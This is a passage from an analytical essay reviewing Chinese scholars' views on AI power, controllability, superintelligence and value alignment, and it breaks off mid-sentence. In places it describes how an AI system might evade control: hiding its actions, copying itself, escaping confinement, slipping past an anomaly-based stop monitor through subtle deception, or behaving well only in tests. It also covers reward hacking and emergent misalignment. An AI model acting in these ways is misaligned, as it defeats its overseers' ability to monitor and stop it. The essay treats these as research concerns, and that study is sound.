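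Other authors disagree about whether AI spreads power or concentrates it. Bu Yanjun (2025), in *Analysing the Power Diffusion Situation under the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced technologies spread decision-making more widely across politics, the economy and society. *The Human Rights Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Legal Governance* warns of an "intelligent Leviathan" that concentrates digital power and harms citizens' equality and freedom. Both could be right, since cheap models may let thousands of small groups do what only ministries could do before, while a few companies control the models.

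In *Leviathan: From Agriculture to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agricultural economist Luo Biliang identifies Leviathans that came before AI. Luo argues that early states favoured wheat and barley because officials could easily count and store the grain, and so tax it. Factory owners later favoured steam engines that suited centralised production. In each age, Luo argues, people wanted efficiency and ended up under closer control. Luo concludes that the real creators of each Leviathan are the "social selection mechanisms" that determine which inventions spread, rather than the engineers.

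An engineer could easily have designed the food safety bureau's system to send a few inspectors to restaurants at random, which would reveal what the ranking misses. But random visits find fewer dirty kitchens, so a bureau that judges its staff by the number of offenders they catch will prefer to leave them out.

Luo's history is less reliable than the argument. Luo dates Edison's Pearl Street power station to 1879, three years too early, and attributes GPT-4's unexpected abilities to training on human feedback, although most of a model's abilities come from its earlier training on text. The mistake about GPT-4 matters more because it suggests that people deliberately chose the model's abilities. Society may choose which AI systems spread without anyone having chosen how a particular system behaves.

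Yuan also places the danger in society, but attributes it to the mode of production. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan argues that capitalists will use AI to replace workers and profit from private data. Yuan considers the risks smaller and controllable under socialism, and claims that China's system has resolved the major ones at the root. Luo makes no such exception for China. Luo's essay opens with the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou, where the organisers combined three million spectators' health codes, purchases and movements into digital profiles, and used discount coupons to steer the crowds. Public ownership would also have done little to help the food safety bureau if its officials had still chosen the system that caught the most offenders.

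### The evidence from Hangzhou

Most of this literature is conceptual. It defines a danger, gives examples and recommends a remedy, but rarely measures anything. Hu Dengfeng and colleagues come closest to an empirical study of government use of AI, with a case study of City Brain, the system Hangzhou uses to manage traffic and other services.

Hangzhou's City Brain processes 80 billion pieces of data a day. It tracks 95 per cent of the city's road traffic through 4,500 cameras and 2,000 sensors, and adjusts the timing of 1,300 traffic lights. The rush-hour congestion index fell by 15 per cent, according to the city transport bureau's 2023 report. The city also created a digital governance team that brought together 38 departments, and the time needed to approve a project fell from 178 days to 45.

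These figures come from official reports and lack a comparison group. Hangzhou was also extending its metro quickly in the years before the Asian Games, which could have reduced congestion by itself. Putting 38 departments in one team may have sped up approvals more than AI did.

The authors also report, without citing a source, that the transport department's control of the data gave it much more say over city projects and made it harder for other departments to get the data. If this is true, the congestion figure is a small example of the problem, because it comes from the department that gained influence and few others have the data to check it.

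The authors propose "adaptive governance" as a remedy, in which technology, rules and values keep correcting one another. A new technology upsets the existing rules, so the government revises them. When the results seem unfair, it changes the technology again. Hangzhou, for example, added a "traffic fairness index" to correct for bias in its traffic system, which shortened suburban commutes. Residents also sent in 1,273 suggestions for improving the city's algorithms. The authors credit the party's central leadership with making such experiments possible while keeping them under control.

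This works best when people can see the error. Drivers notice when a red light lasts too long, but nobody complains about a kitchen that no inspector visited. The authors also worry less about dependence when describing success. They report that Tencent, Huawei and other companies contributed more than 60 per cent of the technical solutions for Guangdong's government cloud, and they call such companies "partners in governance". But such a large share could also mean that Guangdong would find these companies hard to replace.

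### AI as a threat to political security

Zhang and Xu are more concerned with how AI affects the public's loyalty. They use a standard Chinese definition of political security, under which a country's sovereignty, territory, government, political system and ideology are free from foreign interference and its politics are stable. AI could threaten political security if foreign governments use it to spread propaganda or if fake videos destroy trust in politics. It could also do so without hostile intent. If users prefer entertainment to political theory, a recommendation algorithm will show them more entertainment, and the official ideology will gradually lose its audience.

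The algorithm in this case is working as its designers intended, and the company can change it at any time, but the state has lost some control over what people read. Zhang and Xu also discuss a risk closer to the food safety bureau's. An AI model may fit its training data so closely that it gives bad advice about new cases. If officials cannot inspect the data or the model's reasoning, false information can pass straight into government decisions.

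Their evidence is mostly second-hand and does not always support the point. They cite 30 "deepfake" videos that Reuters found during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, but add that most showed protests from 2017 with a false description, a kind of deception that does not require AI. They also cite a 2018 survey in which 19 per cent of Americans were unwilling to vote because they feared outside interference with the voting system. From this they infer that AI can change people's political opinions, which the survey did not test.

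Zhang and Xu think control is still possible. They refer to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the philosopher David Collingridge, under which people cannot foresee what harm a new technology will do, and by the time they see the harm, society depends on the technology too much to control it easily. They think AI in politics is still a considerable way from that point. They recommend audits of algorithms, better public understanding of AI, and human checks on what algorithms recommend.

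Liu Weibing (2024), of Fudan University's School of Marxism, takes the ideological worry further in *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范*, arguing that AI can generate ideology as well as distribute it. Liu holds that using AI according to socialist principles would remove the risk at its source and, like Yuan, trusts the system that would control AI.

### A state that is too powerful

Tao Dongfeng, a professor of Chinese literature, has the opposite fear. Tao's essay *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, which the newsletter Sinification presented to English readers, warns that AI could lead to a new totalitarianism. Tao argues that a ruler who wanted absolute loyalty would not need ideological education or threats of violence, because "simply implanting a tiny, completely invisible chip is sufficient".

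In Wang and Hu's terms, the chip would give the state unlimited capacity, and the state would no longer have to persuade anyone or send the police. An engineer might call the chip in Tao's example fully under control, because it works perfectly and does what its owner wants, but the people with chips in their heads would have lost control. For Tao, the danger lies in what the state could do with the chip, so keeping it in the state's hands does not solve the problem.

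The chip is speculation, and Tao relies mainly on foreign examples, including fiction and work on Nazism. Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a China scholar who introduced the translation, calls this "edge-ball", the skill of pushing political limits without crossing them. Shi-Kupfer was surprised that the essay had stayed online in China, and suggests the authorities may have wanted to see how readers would respond.

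There is firmer evidence that AI already strengthens the Chinese state against its citizens. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of unrest across China, and found that these governments bought more of it after unrest. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but this effect was weaker where the police had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers.

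## Do Chinese scholars think advanced AI can be controlled at all?

Chinese scholars disagree about whether advanced AI can be controlled, though ten years ago it seemed safe to assume that AI would do what its users wanted. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016), an essay on "strong AI" and ethics, held that the machines of the time could go out of control only in the way that an aircraft or a dam can. Some scholars ask whether a more capable machine could ever have purposes opposed to ours. Others think it could, and ask whether any institution would stop people from building one.

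### Ownership

Yuan Wei bases the claim that socialism makes the risks of AI controllable on an argument about what AI is. Yuan argues that people who fear AI will rule them assume it is a kind of person, only more capable. For Yuan, what makes someone a person is *practice* (实践), the Marxist term for the purposeful activity by which people change the world and themselves. Marx illustrated this purposefulness by writing that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect first builds the house in the mind.

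Yuan argues that AI has no such plan. It carries out instructions, and even when it learns, its algorithm fixes the method and range of that learning. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. Yuan concludes that AI is a tool, "machine 2.0", that cannot rule anybody, and that its benefits and dangers come from how people use it. How people use it depends on who owns it and what their society values, and the mode of production determines both.

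Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, draws on Marx's *Capital* to reach a similar conclusion. Liu argues that AI could give people more free time and wealth, but that under private ownership it brings unemployment and inequality instead, and that only public ownership can resolve this paradox.

This explains some harms well. If a factory installs robots that halve the work, the owner decides whether the workers get shorter hours or lose their jobs. But other harms do not come from anything the owner wants. OpenAI researchers once trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. It kept circling even as the boat caught fire and hit other boats.

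The system had no plan in Marx's sense and did not know it was in a race. It did what raised its score, and it would have done the same for a state-owned laboratory. Yuan finds it reassuring that AI only follows its algorithm, but in this case following the algorithm caused the problem.

The computer scientist Li Guojie (2026), in *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, agrees with Yuan that AI is not artificial consciousness and objects to phrases like "machine values". But Li thinks people should fear "unconscious intelligence" that has no kill switch and can keep changing the real world. If Li is right, AI could lack everything Yuan says it lacks and still be uncontrollable.

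Other philosophers doubt that AI must lack these things. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun argue that the obstacles to AI's development can in principle be overcome. They defend the possibility of machine consciousness with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that something other than a brain could have it. Yuan's claim that AI cannot create anything new was already doubtful in 2021. *人工智能风险研究* (Wang Yanyu, 2020) had described programs that learn from known chemical reactions and create new substances.

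Not all scholars of Marxism share Yuan's confidence. Wang Xingfu (汪, 2023) asks in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* whether an AI with humanlike consciousness, but without human limits on memory and endurance, might take people's "throne".

Ownership could still affect control indirectly. A company losing customers to a rival has a reason to release a system before testing it properly. A public laboratory might be able to wait, though a ministry with a deadline might hurry too. Yuan infers the advantages of socialism from its aims and offers no evidence of how Chinese ministries or state-owned companies use AI.

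### Choice and sacrifice

Liu Yongmou, of Renmin University, thinks that whether people can control technology depends on whether they have the will and courage to do so and, more importantly, on what they are prepared to sacrifice. *The Ethics of Technology* (2023), an essay by Liu that the platform Mana published in Arabic, treats control as the practical question behind an old dispute among philosophers. Some regard technology as a tool, while others, such as Langdon Winner, think it has a momentum of its own. According to Liu, no experiment can settle the dispute, because both views are philosophical ideas rather than scientific theories.

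Liu uses smartphones as an example. People who want to control their smartphone addiction have to give up some of the pleasure the phone brings. Similarly, when a town's residents complain that traffic is uncontrollable, they may mean that they refuse to drive less. Liu calls this the choice theory of technological control.

People must make these choices without knowing what AI will become, which Liu calls a "new veil of ignorance". The philosopher John Rawls used the original veil to ask what rules people would agree on if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor. The ignorance Rawls imagined makes people fairer, but our ignorance about AI is real and may simply make us choose badly.

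Choice also gives people control only while they can still act on it. A phone can't prevent its owner from switching it off, but an AI system that hid what it was doing or copied itself elsewhere might, and by then it would be too late to find the courage to switch it off. Liu also says generative AI will certainly continue to develop because countries are competing over technology, so people should guide it rather than try to restrict it. But if nobody can refuse the technology, people can choose only how to live with it.

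In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, start from the principle that not everything technically possible ought to be done. They propose assessments before decisions, rules that adapt as the technology changes, and reviews at each stage. These measures would at least give people regular chances to choose before a system became too useful to give up.

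Liu Yongmou has also applied the idea of limits to government's use of technology. In *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向* (2023), Liu and Tan Taicheng defend "limited governance by technology" (有限技术治理). They argue that officials should use technology where it makes government more efficient, but keep it under control and remember that it works only for certain problems. They value technology for its efficiency and say its results should not be taken as the truth.

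Liu and Tan's main example is the health code, a phone app that Chinese authorities used during the Covid-19 pandemic to decide who could travel or enter a building. Some local governments misused it, and others proposed a "civility code" for citizens' behaviour. Some people forged the code's screen to get around the restrictions. Officials could also leave the work to the software and blame an "upgrade" when something went wrong. Liu and Tan therefore want legal limits on the power of both officials and technical experts.

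The health code supports Liu's theory up to a point. In December 2022 the government stopped requiring it in most places, which shows that people can abandon even a nationwide system. But the code could not oppose the decision, and the people who had to show it every day had little part in that decision.

Liu and Tan are less convincing on the 2023 appeals to halt ChatGPT. They reject the appeals as based on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic whatever people do. But the best-known appeal asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, a request that makes sense only if people can decide to stop. Writing about the same appeal, Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences whom Liu and Tan quote, complained that nobody had taken seriously the idea of proportionate governance behind existing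 ethical principles.

### Closed settings

Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, focuses on the setting in which a system operates. In a 2020 article, Chen presented "closed scenarios" (封闭性场景) as the way to bring AI into industry. Broadly, a scenario is closed if a finite set of factors describes everything relevant to the task, or if a finite set of data can represent every case the system will meet. Chen's stricter version also requires that the system's mistakes not be fatal.

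Go is closed because the board and the rules never change. Public roads are not closed, and in 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car's automatic system failed to recognise the white side of a lorry in strong sunlight. Chen's criterion is useful because engineers who cannot perfect a machine can often change its surroundings. For example, a bus company could run driverless buses in a fenced lane, where they would never meet a lorry crossing the road.

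Today's open-ended agents do not meet the criterion. The agent that buys a hospital's medicines, for example, reads messages from suppliers and deals with other companies' software, and some people may write messages specifically to mislead it. No finite set of examples covers everything they might try. The hospital could limit the agent to approved suppliers and fixed order forms, but the agent would then lose much of its flexibility. If the agent got a dose of insulin wrong, the mistake could be fatal.

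A closed setting does not guarantee control either. The boat-racing game was a small environment with fixed rules, and the system still did something its makers did not want. Chen could reply that its makers had not fully specified what counted as success, but then the criterion works only once somebody has stated the goal correctly, which is often the hardest part.

Chen does not expect closed settings to prevent every risk. Wang Yanyu reports that Chen lists "technical loss of control" as a separate risk from misuse and bad management, and would ban particular technologies if scientific analysis showed they were too dangerous.

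### Ethics codes and companies' promises

Wang Yanyu, who studies the history of science and technology policy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubts that such limits would hold. Like Yuan, Wang dismisses the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and decides to rule humanity, because neuroscientists cannot yet explain how consciousness arises. But Wang also describes a second kind of strong AI, which would not have to be conscious and is defined only by its ability to change its goals or form new ones and then act on them.

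Wang describes seven ways it might happen. A weapon might gradually take over decisions from its operator, or machines might learn from one another. A system might learn from its users without going through its developer, improve its own code, or change its behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. It might also develop goals from a model of itself, or incorporate features of a living brain.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Wang cites a Russian robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory in 2016, but many people suspected a publicity stunt. Another of Wang's examples, Google's AutoML, designed other AI systems in 2017, but its engineers had specified what it should look for. Wang also counts the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX as AI out of control. A faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly, but the software was following a fairly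 simple rule and had no goals of its own. This failure of automation is the kind of loss of control that the 2016 essay described.

Wang's evidence about institutions is stronger. By 2020, governments, companies and other bodies had issued more than 70 sets of ethical rules for AI, most of which carried no penalties. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at the United Nations in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons.

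Companies were no more reliable. Google decided to leave Project Maven, an American military AI programme, after thousands of employees objected. Amazon meanwhile promoted its image-recognition research to the Pentagon. In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX examined 50 technology companies and rated 21 of them as high concern.

Individual researchers can refuse dangerous work, but others will continue it. Joseph Redmon, who created the popular image-recognition system YOLO, stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Another researcher replied that scientists should warn people about such uses rather than stop working. Many researchers also want to make AI more autonomous, so Wang thinks that, given enough time, they will probably build AI that forms its own goals.

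These cases show that voluntary restraint is weak, but not that every kind of restraint must fail. The governments in Geneva never accepted a ban, so that case is little evidence of how well a ban would work. Wang proposes laws with penalties, "red lines" for research, and a new field of study on the risks of machines. But lawmakers would have to recognise dangerous research before it produced a dangerous system, and Wang admits that people often cannot tell whether a new AI technique will do harm, or how.

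### The engineers' three sources of danger

Engineers have tried to say more precisely where the danger comes from. One attempt is Gao Wen's 2021 paper with Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Huang Tiejun and others, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*. Huang now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work under a project whose title includes *zizhu kekong*, the supply-chain sense of "controllable", but the paper is about how machines behave.

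They name three sources of danger:

- People cannot explain how a model reaches its results.
- Its algorithms and hardware are unreliable.
- It may develop an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.

They would assess a system by its capability, motive and behaviour. Behaviour alone may not reveal the other two. A locksmith can open your front door but has no wish to, while a burglar may wish to but lack the skill. If both walk past the house, an assessor who looked only at their behaviour could not tell them apart.

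Motive is the hardest to assess. If engineers cannot explain how a model works, they have to infer its motives from its behaviour, and a system with bad motives might behave well until it had a chance to act on them. Engineers would have to overcome the authors' first source of danger before they could assess motive reliably.

The authors recommend making models easier to interpret, strictly limiting their basic values during research, and choosing their motives before use. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article, finds their ideas similar to Western work but often confused. They want AI to develop something like human consciousness, but elsewhere treat consciousness as the reason it might escape control. They also suggest evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many random variations, as a feasible way to give AI human values, but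 then say this would be extremely difficult and might require copying an entire human brain.

Li Guojie's objection to Yuan also applies to the engineers' third source of danger. If an unconscious system can do serious harm, engineers who wait for signs of consciousness may miss the danger.

Logogram reports that Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, thinks people cannot make intelligent machines obey completely, because such machines need some freedom and initiative. In 2022 Zhang added that people had already lost control of neural networks while their intelligence was still rudimentary.

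Zhang is right that a machine that waits for every instruction is not much use, but it can be free to choose its means without being free to choose its ends, just as a taxi driver can choose the route to a passenger's destination. Control becomes harder when people cannot tell where the machine's actions are leading, which could happen long before it developed goals of its own.

### The case for slowing down

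Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thinks superintelligence would be less controllable than artificial general intelligence because people would probably not understand many of its thoughts and actions. In an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng describes artificial general intelligence as a tool with roughly human abilities, and superintelligence as more like a living thing that would surpass people in every respect. Zeng says even a small difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the effects.

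Developers now commonly train models with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and it learns to give answers like the ones they rate highly. Zeng expects this to fail with superintelligence. A likely reason is that people cannot sensibly rate work they do not understand. If a system proposed a new drug and backed it with ten thousand pages of chemistry, the raters might approve it simply because the chemistry looked convincing.

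Zeng hopes that a superintelligence could develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself instead of merely following rules imposed from outside. But people who cannot understand its thoughts would struggle to tell real altruism from a good imitation, and the morality it developed might not give much importance to humans.

Zeng thinks it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety until these problems are solved. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang gave a reason for such caution in a 2018 essay. The researcher Jeffrey Ding translated it into English in *The Bostrom of China?*, whose title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence. In a passage that Yuan quotes and disputes, Zhao warns that if AI overthrew the human order, it would irreversibly end humanity, or at least human history. Societies usually learn to control a technology from its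 accidents, but they could not learn from this one.

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, objects to such pessimism in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019). He accepts that superintelligence might dominate or even destroy humanity. But people have also increased their own intellectual powers by inventing AI, and Han thinks they must now consciously take part in their own evolution. This is a reason to hope that future people will be better at controlling AI than we are. It does not show that they will improve as fast as AI, which engineers can copy and retrain much faster than a generation can grow up.

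Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 appeal for a pause but has since preferred strengthening defenses to limiting AI's capabilities. According to Logogram, he said in 2025 that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. This would preserve the benefits of more capable AI. But Logogram points out that Huang's laboratory has not produced much safety research, and defenders may need time to develop protections against capabilities they have never seen.

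*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, makes a more general objection to caution. It warns that "risk anxiety" leads people to treat all AI as alike and all its risks as if they would arrive together, and then to demand strict regulation of everything. This criticism mostly does not apply to Zeng's proposal, because it singles out superintelligence. Zeng thinks developers can manage familiar problems such as privacy leaks by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. The proposal's weakness is that Zeng does not say what evidence would show that it was safe to speed up again.

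### Superintelligence as a different kind of risk

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that superintelligence changes what risk means. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), Yang rejects the view that AI is progressing smoothly from narrow systems to superintelligence, and compares its development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. In Yang's view, AI is turning from a tool into an agent, it may come to produce knowledge on its own, and its arrival may change how human beings exist.

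Yang then led a report for the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual way of managing AI risk, in which experts identify a danger, measure its probability and severity, and then act against it. They say this approach wrongly assumes that AI develops continuously, that its risks fall into neat levels, and that AI will remain a tool.

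They argue that none of these steps would work with superintelligence. A risk would grow out of long interaction between people and AI, so nobody could say exactly where it began. Experts could not calculate its probability because they could not predict how the AI would behave or how far people would depend on it. The AI would also change the people meant to judge the risk. Someone who has asked an AI for advice every day for ten years may no longer be able to say what they would have wanted without it.

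They call this a "spherical risk" (球状风险). The term comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described people as living inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a couple to the "globe" of a nation. AI creates new spaces of this kind, and the danger comes from the relationship itself.

Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American. They report that Gavalas became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later, and that his father sued Google. They also say the chatbot manipulated Gavalas and cut him off from the real world, but they cite no source for the conversations.

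The case shows why checking a chatbot's answers one at a time may miss a danger that builds up over weeks. But Gemini was an ordinary commercial product, so the case cannot show that superintelligence brings a new kind of risk, nor does it show that measurement is useless. Researchers could study how often long conversations make users more isolated, just as doctors measure the risks of alcohol even though drinking affects the drinker's judgement. Google could change the product in response.

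Yang and colleagues propose an "intelligent contract" between people and AI. A monitor would compare how well the AI predicts each piece of incoming text with how well a reference model does. It would add up the differences and stop the AI if the total passed a limit:

D = Σ [L(current) − L(reference)], with a stop if D > τ

L is the prediction error and τ is the limit that people have set. With a limit of 1.5, three successive differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would stop the system because they add up to 1.6. A second program would then look for conflicting duties. For example, a rescuer may have to break down a door to save someone, although the law forbids damaging the property. Because anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, the program would mark the conflicting statement as "both" true and false and pass it to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members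 of the public.

The formula measures how unusual a situation is for the AI, not how wrong its action would be, so it might stop the system over a harmless poem in a rare dialect and miss a skilful deception that contains nothing unusual. The person behind the locked door also cannot wait for a committee to meet. Most seriously, the design assumes that the AI will let the monitor stop it, and whether a superintelligence would do so is what people would most need to know.

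The proposal is also inconsistent about who would be in charge. The committee is supposed to guarantee human beings the final decision, but when the parties revise the contract, a superintelligence would have a vote equal to that of any person. The stated reason is that an unequal contract would really be a command, which people would be too weak to enforce on a superintelligence. But people would be just as weak if the superintelligence broke an equal contract.

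Hobbes's social contract depended on everyone having something to fear, since even the weakest could kill the strongest. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from us, and it might copy itself a million times and ask for a million votes. The Chinese edition of the report concedes that each line of such a contract might be open to reinterpretation. It still favors a contract over confinement, because the parties can amend a contract and it expects a superintelligence to escape confinement.

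Their idea about timing is more useful. They retell an ancient story from the *Han Feizi* in which the physician Bian Que warns Duke Huan of Cai that he has a disease in his skin, which a hot compress would cure. The duke feels well and refuses treatment. He ignores further warnings as the disease moves into his flesh and then his stomach. When it reaches his bone marrow, Bian Que sees him from a distance and runs away, because the disease can no longer be treated.

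Yang and colleagues write that ethical guidance is enough for a risk in the skin, that compulsory measures suit the next stages, and that the law deals with a risk that has reached the marrow. In their own story, however, nothing works at that last stage. If AI risks develop as in the story, governments would need to use the law while the systems still seem harmless.

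## What do Chinese scholars object to in value alignment?

Zeng Yi fears that people will fail to align superintelligence with human values. Other Chinese scholars doubt that alignment is the right aim. Some think a machine cannot learn human values, while others worry about who would choose the values it learned.

These objections concern two problems. Suppose an AI system opens and closes the gates of a reservoir that rice farmers share with a town. The *technical problem* is getting the system to do what a given person intends. It remains unsolved if the operators tell the system to keep the farmers' canal full and it learns to flood only the few metres around the water gauge. The *political problem* is deciding whose intentions should count. A system that does exactly what the mayor wants may still leave the farmers without water because nobody consulted them.

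### How the term spread

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, ethicists at Southeast University in Nanjing, give a short history of value alignment in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026). They begin with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942. They then turn to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. They credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the term "value alignment", in 2014.

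The term became popular in China after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 Liu Chao (2023), a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, described the discussion as "in full swing". That autumn Chinese research groups published three surveys of alignment and evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Philosophers and ethicists soon joined the discussion. Sun and Wang cite five articles from 2024 with "value alignment" in the title. In January 2024 Liu Yongmou published a newspaper article calling AI alignment "a dangerous attempt".

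Authors use "value alignment" to mean different things. To engineers it often means a set of training methods, such as learning from human feedback, and tests of the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* describes one such test, FLAMES, which scores Chinese-language answers for fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality. Its definition of morality includes traditional virtues such as harmony and courtesy. The best of the 12 models tested, Anthropic's Claude, scored only 63 per cent. Management scholars such as Wang, Zhang and Zhu (2026) use the term to mean that a company's AI follows the company's own norms.

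Alignment can also mean conformity with official values. *C-VARC* (2025) presents a large collection of rules for aligning language models, based on the 12 "core socialist values" and 50 more specific values derived from them. But engineers still have to decide what the official words mean. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) matches some of them to Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of values. It matches "democracy" with independence, creativity and choosing one's own goals, and "rule of law" with social order. "Prosperity" has no match. Someone else might have matched democracy with voting, or the rule of law with limits on officials, so an engineer who trains a model on these matches also takes a side in a political argument.

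### Can a machine learn human values?

Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, asks whether alignment is desirable and whether it is possible. *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xia, 2025) first lists the political objections. Humanity has no single set of values, and values change over time. Aligning AI with one set could strengthen those that already dominate, often the values of white, middle-class Western men, and give more power to whoever operates the system.

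But most of Xia's argument is technical. Xia thinks current AI misbehaves because it is not intelligent enough. When King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, he did not mean his food or his daughter. A person would have understood this, but a machine that follows the literal words would not.

Xia takes the explanation from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Much of what people know is skill that nobody has written down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, or how a carer should adjust when a patient flinches. Even a machine that had all this knowledge would have to work out which parts mattered. Xia illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots that must fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it:

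- The first robot pulls out the trolley that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same trolley.
- The second tries to work out every consequence of moving the trolley, and the bomb explodes while it is still thinking about the colour of the walls.
- The third tries to sort the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and runs out of time too.

Xia argues that some things matter more to people than others because people have bodies with needs. For the same to be true of AI, engineers would have to give it a vulnerable body of its own. But an AI with its own needs would also form its own values, which might be hostile to people. At that point, Xia wants to replace alignment with "value symbiosis" (价值共生), which has two principles.

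The first is mutual benefit, meaning that each side should do better when the other does well. Xia suggests giving machines a preference for deserts, so that they don't compete with people for land, and leaving electricity generation to humans, so that machines continue to need them. The second is mutual recognition, meaning that people and machines accept each other's values as worthwhile in themselves. Xia adds this because people have often fought over religion and ideology even when they had no material reason to.

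More recent evidence undermines Xia's view that machines cannot pick up unstated intentions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even recommended that AI enslave humans. When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The model had apparently picked up the intention behind the code, and it became more dangerous as a result.

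Symbiosis also depends on solving the technical problem of alignment, which it is supposed to replace. Somebody has to make the machines prefer deserts and ensure that they still do after they become more capable than their designers. A superintelligence could also end its dependence on people by building its own power stations. Xia sees this danger and says that people must not let it control all production or become more general than humans, but does not explain how they would prevent this.

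The political objections are harder to answer. Xia describes alignment as matching one machine ethics to one human ethics, but many alignment researchers do not. *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment* (2025), a review of the field, defines alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. *PICACO* (2025) presents a method for finding an instruction that gets a model to respect several values at once in its answers, and Confucianism is one of its test cases.

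Such methods help once somebody has chosen the values. *PICACO* still had to define Confucianism as benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, a choice with which a Confucian might disagree. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of research on alignment in its social setting, also finds that this research concentrates on technical optimisation and safety constraints. Xia is therefore wrong about how alignment researchers define their goal, but has a point about where most of them put their effort.

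Xia favors alignment for today's limited AI and symbiosis for superintelligence, but expects each solution to create a new risk.

### Could people end up aligned with AI?

Sun and Wang cite Xia's idea of symbiosis with approval but are more worried about people. They define "reverse value alignment" (逆向价值对齐) as people starting to align with AI rather than the other way around. They compare it to Hegel's account of a master who relies on a servant for so long that the master becomes the dependent one.

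Sun and Wang describe three stages. In *value deception* (价值欺骗), AI appears to share human values when it does not. A model may learn to behave well in tests, or a company may advertise a product as ethical without checking that it is. In the *transfer of sovereignty* (主权让渡), people start to think and write in ways that suit the machine, and ask it what is right. In *reverse colonisation* (逆向殖民), AI's way of thinking becomes the standard for society, and people neglect whatever cannot be calculated. Sun and Wang stress that AI need not plan any of this, because people may do it to themselves in their hurry to use the technology.

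The first stage combines a technical problem, models that deceive their testers, with a regulatory one, companies that deceive their customers. Sun and Wang's evidence on deceptive models is weak. They cite a study that found no significant difference between people's moral attitudes to deception by AI and by humans, which doesn't show whether AI deceives anyone.

The later stages could happen even if engineers solved the technical problem. Suppose the farmers and the town ask the reservoir system every year how much water each deserves. Eventually they may think its answer is fair simply because they are used to it. The system would then be doing what everyone intends, but their intentions would have come from the system. The Fudan report on superintelligence contains a similar worry about people who judge AI after years of relying on it.

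An alignment researcher could accept this and study the influence in both directions. The 2025 review already describes alignment as a process between people and machines that must manage the cognitive limits of both. Researchers could ask the farmers and the town what they think is fair before they see the system's answer, and compare their views over several years. Sun and Wang don't report such measurements, so it is unclear how far their second stage has gone.

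They propose three remedies. The first is to treat AI as an equal in principle, although they accept that it is only a "quasi-subject" today. The second is to give it a body, for reasons much like Xia's. The third is to limit its lifespan, abilities, resources and influence, because they think human values come from knowing that life is short.

Treating AI as an equal requires knowing what kind of thing it is, and Chinese authors sometimes set a low standard for seeing it as something like a subject. Luo and Li (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, see the beginnings of a quasi-subject in the way Hangzhou's City Brain adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, though a thermostat also adjusts to its surroundings. They still want developers to build ethical principles into AI, so they have not given up on alignment.

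The limit on lifespan is the most practical of Sun and Wang's ideas. They suggest a "decay function" that gradually reduces what a system can do. They do not give a formula, but a simple version would be:

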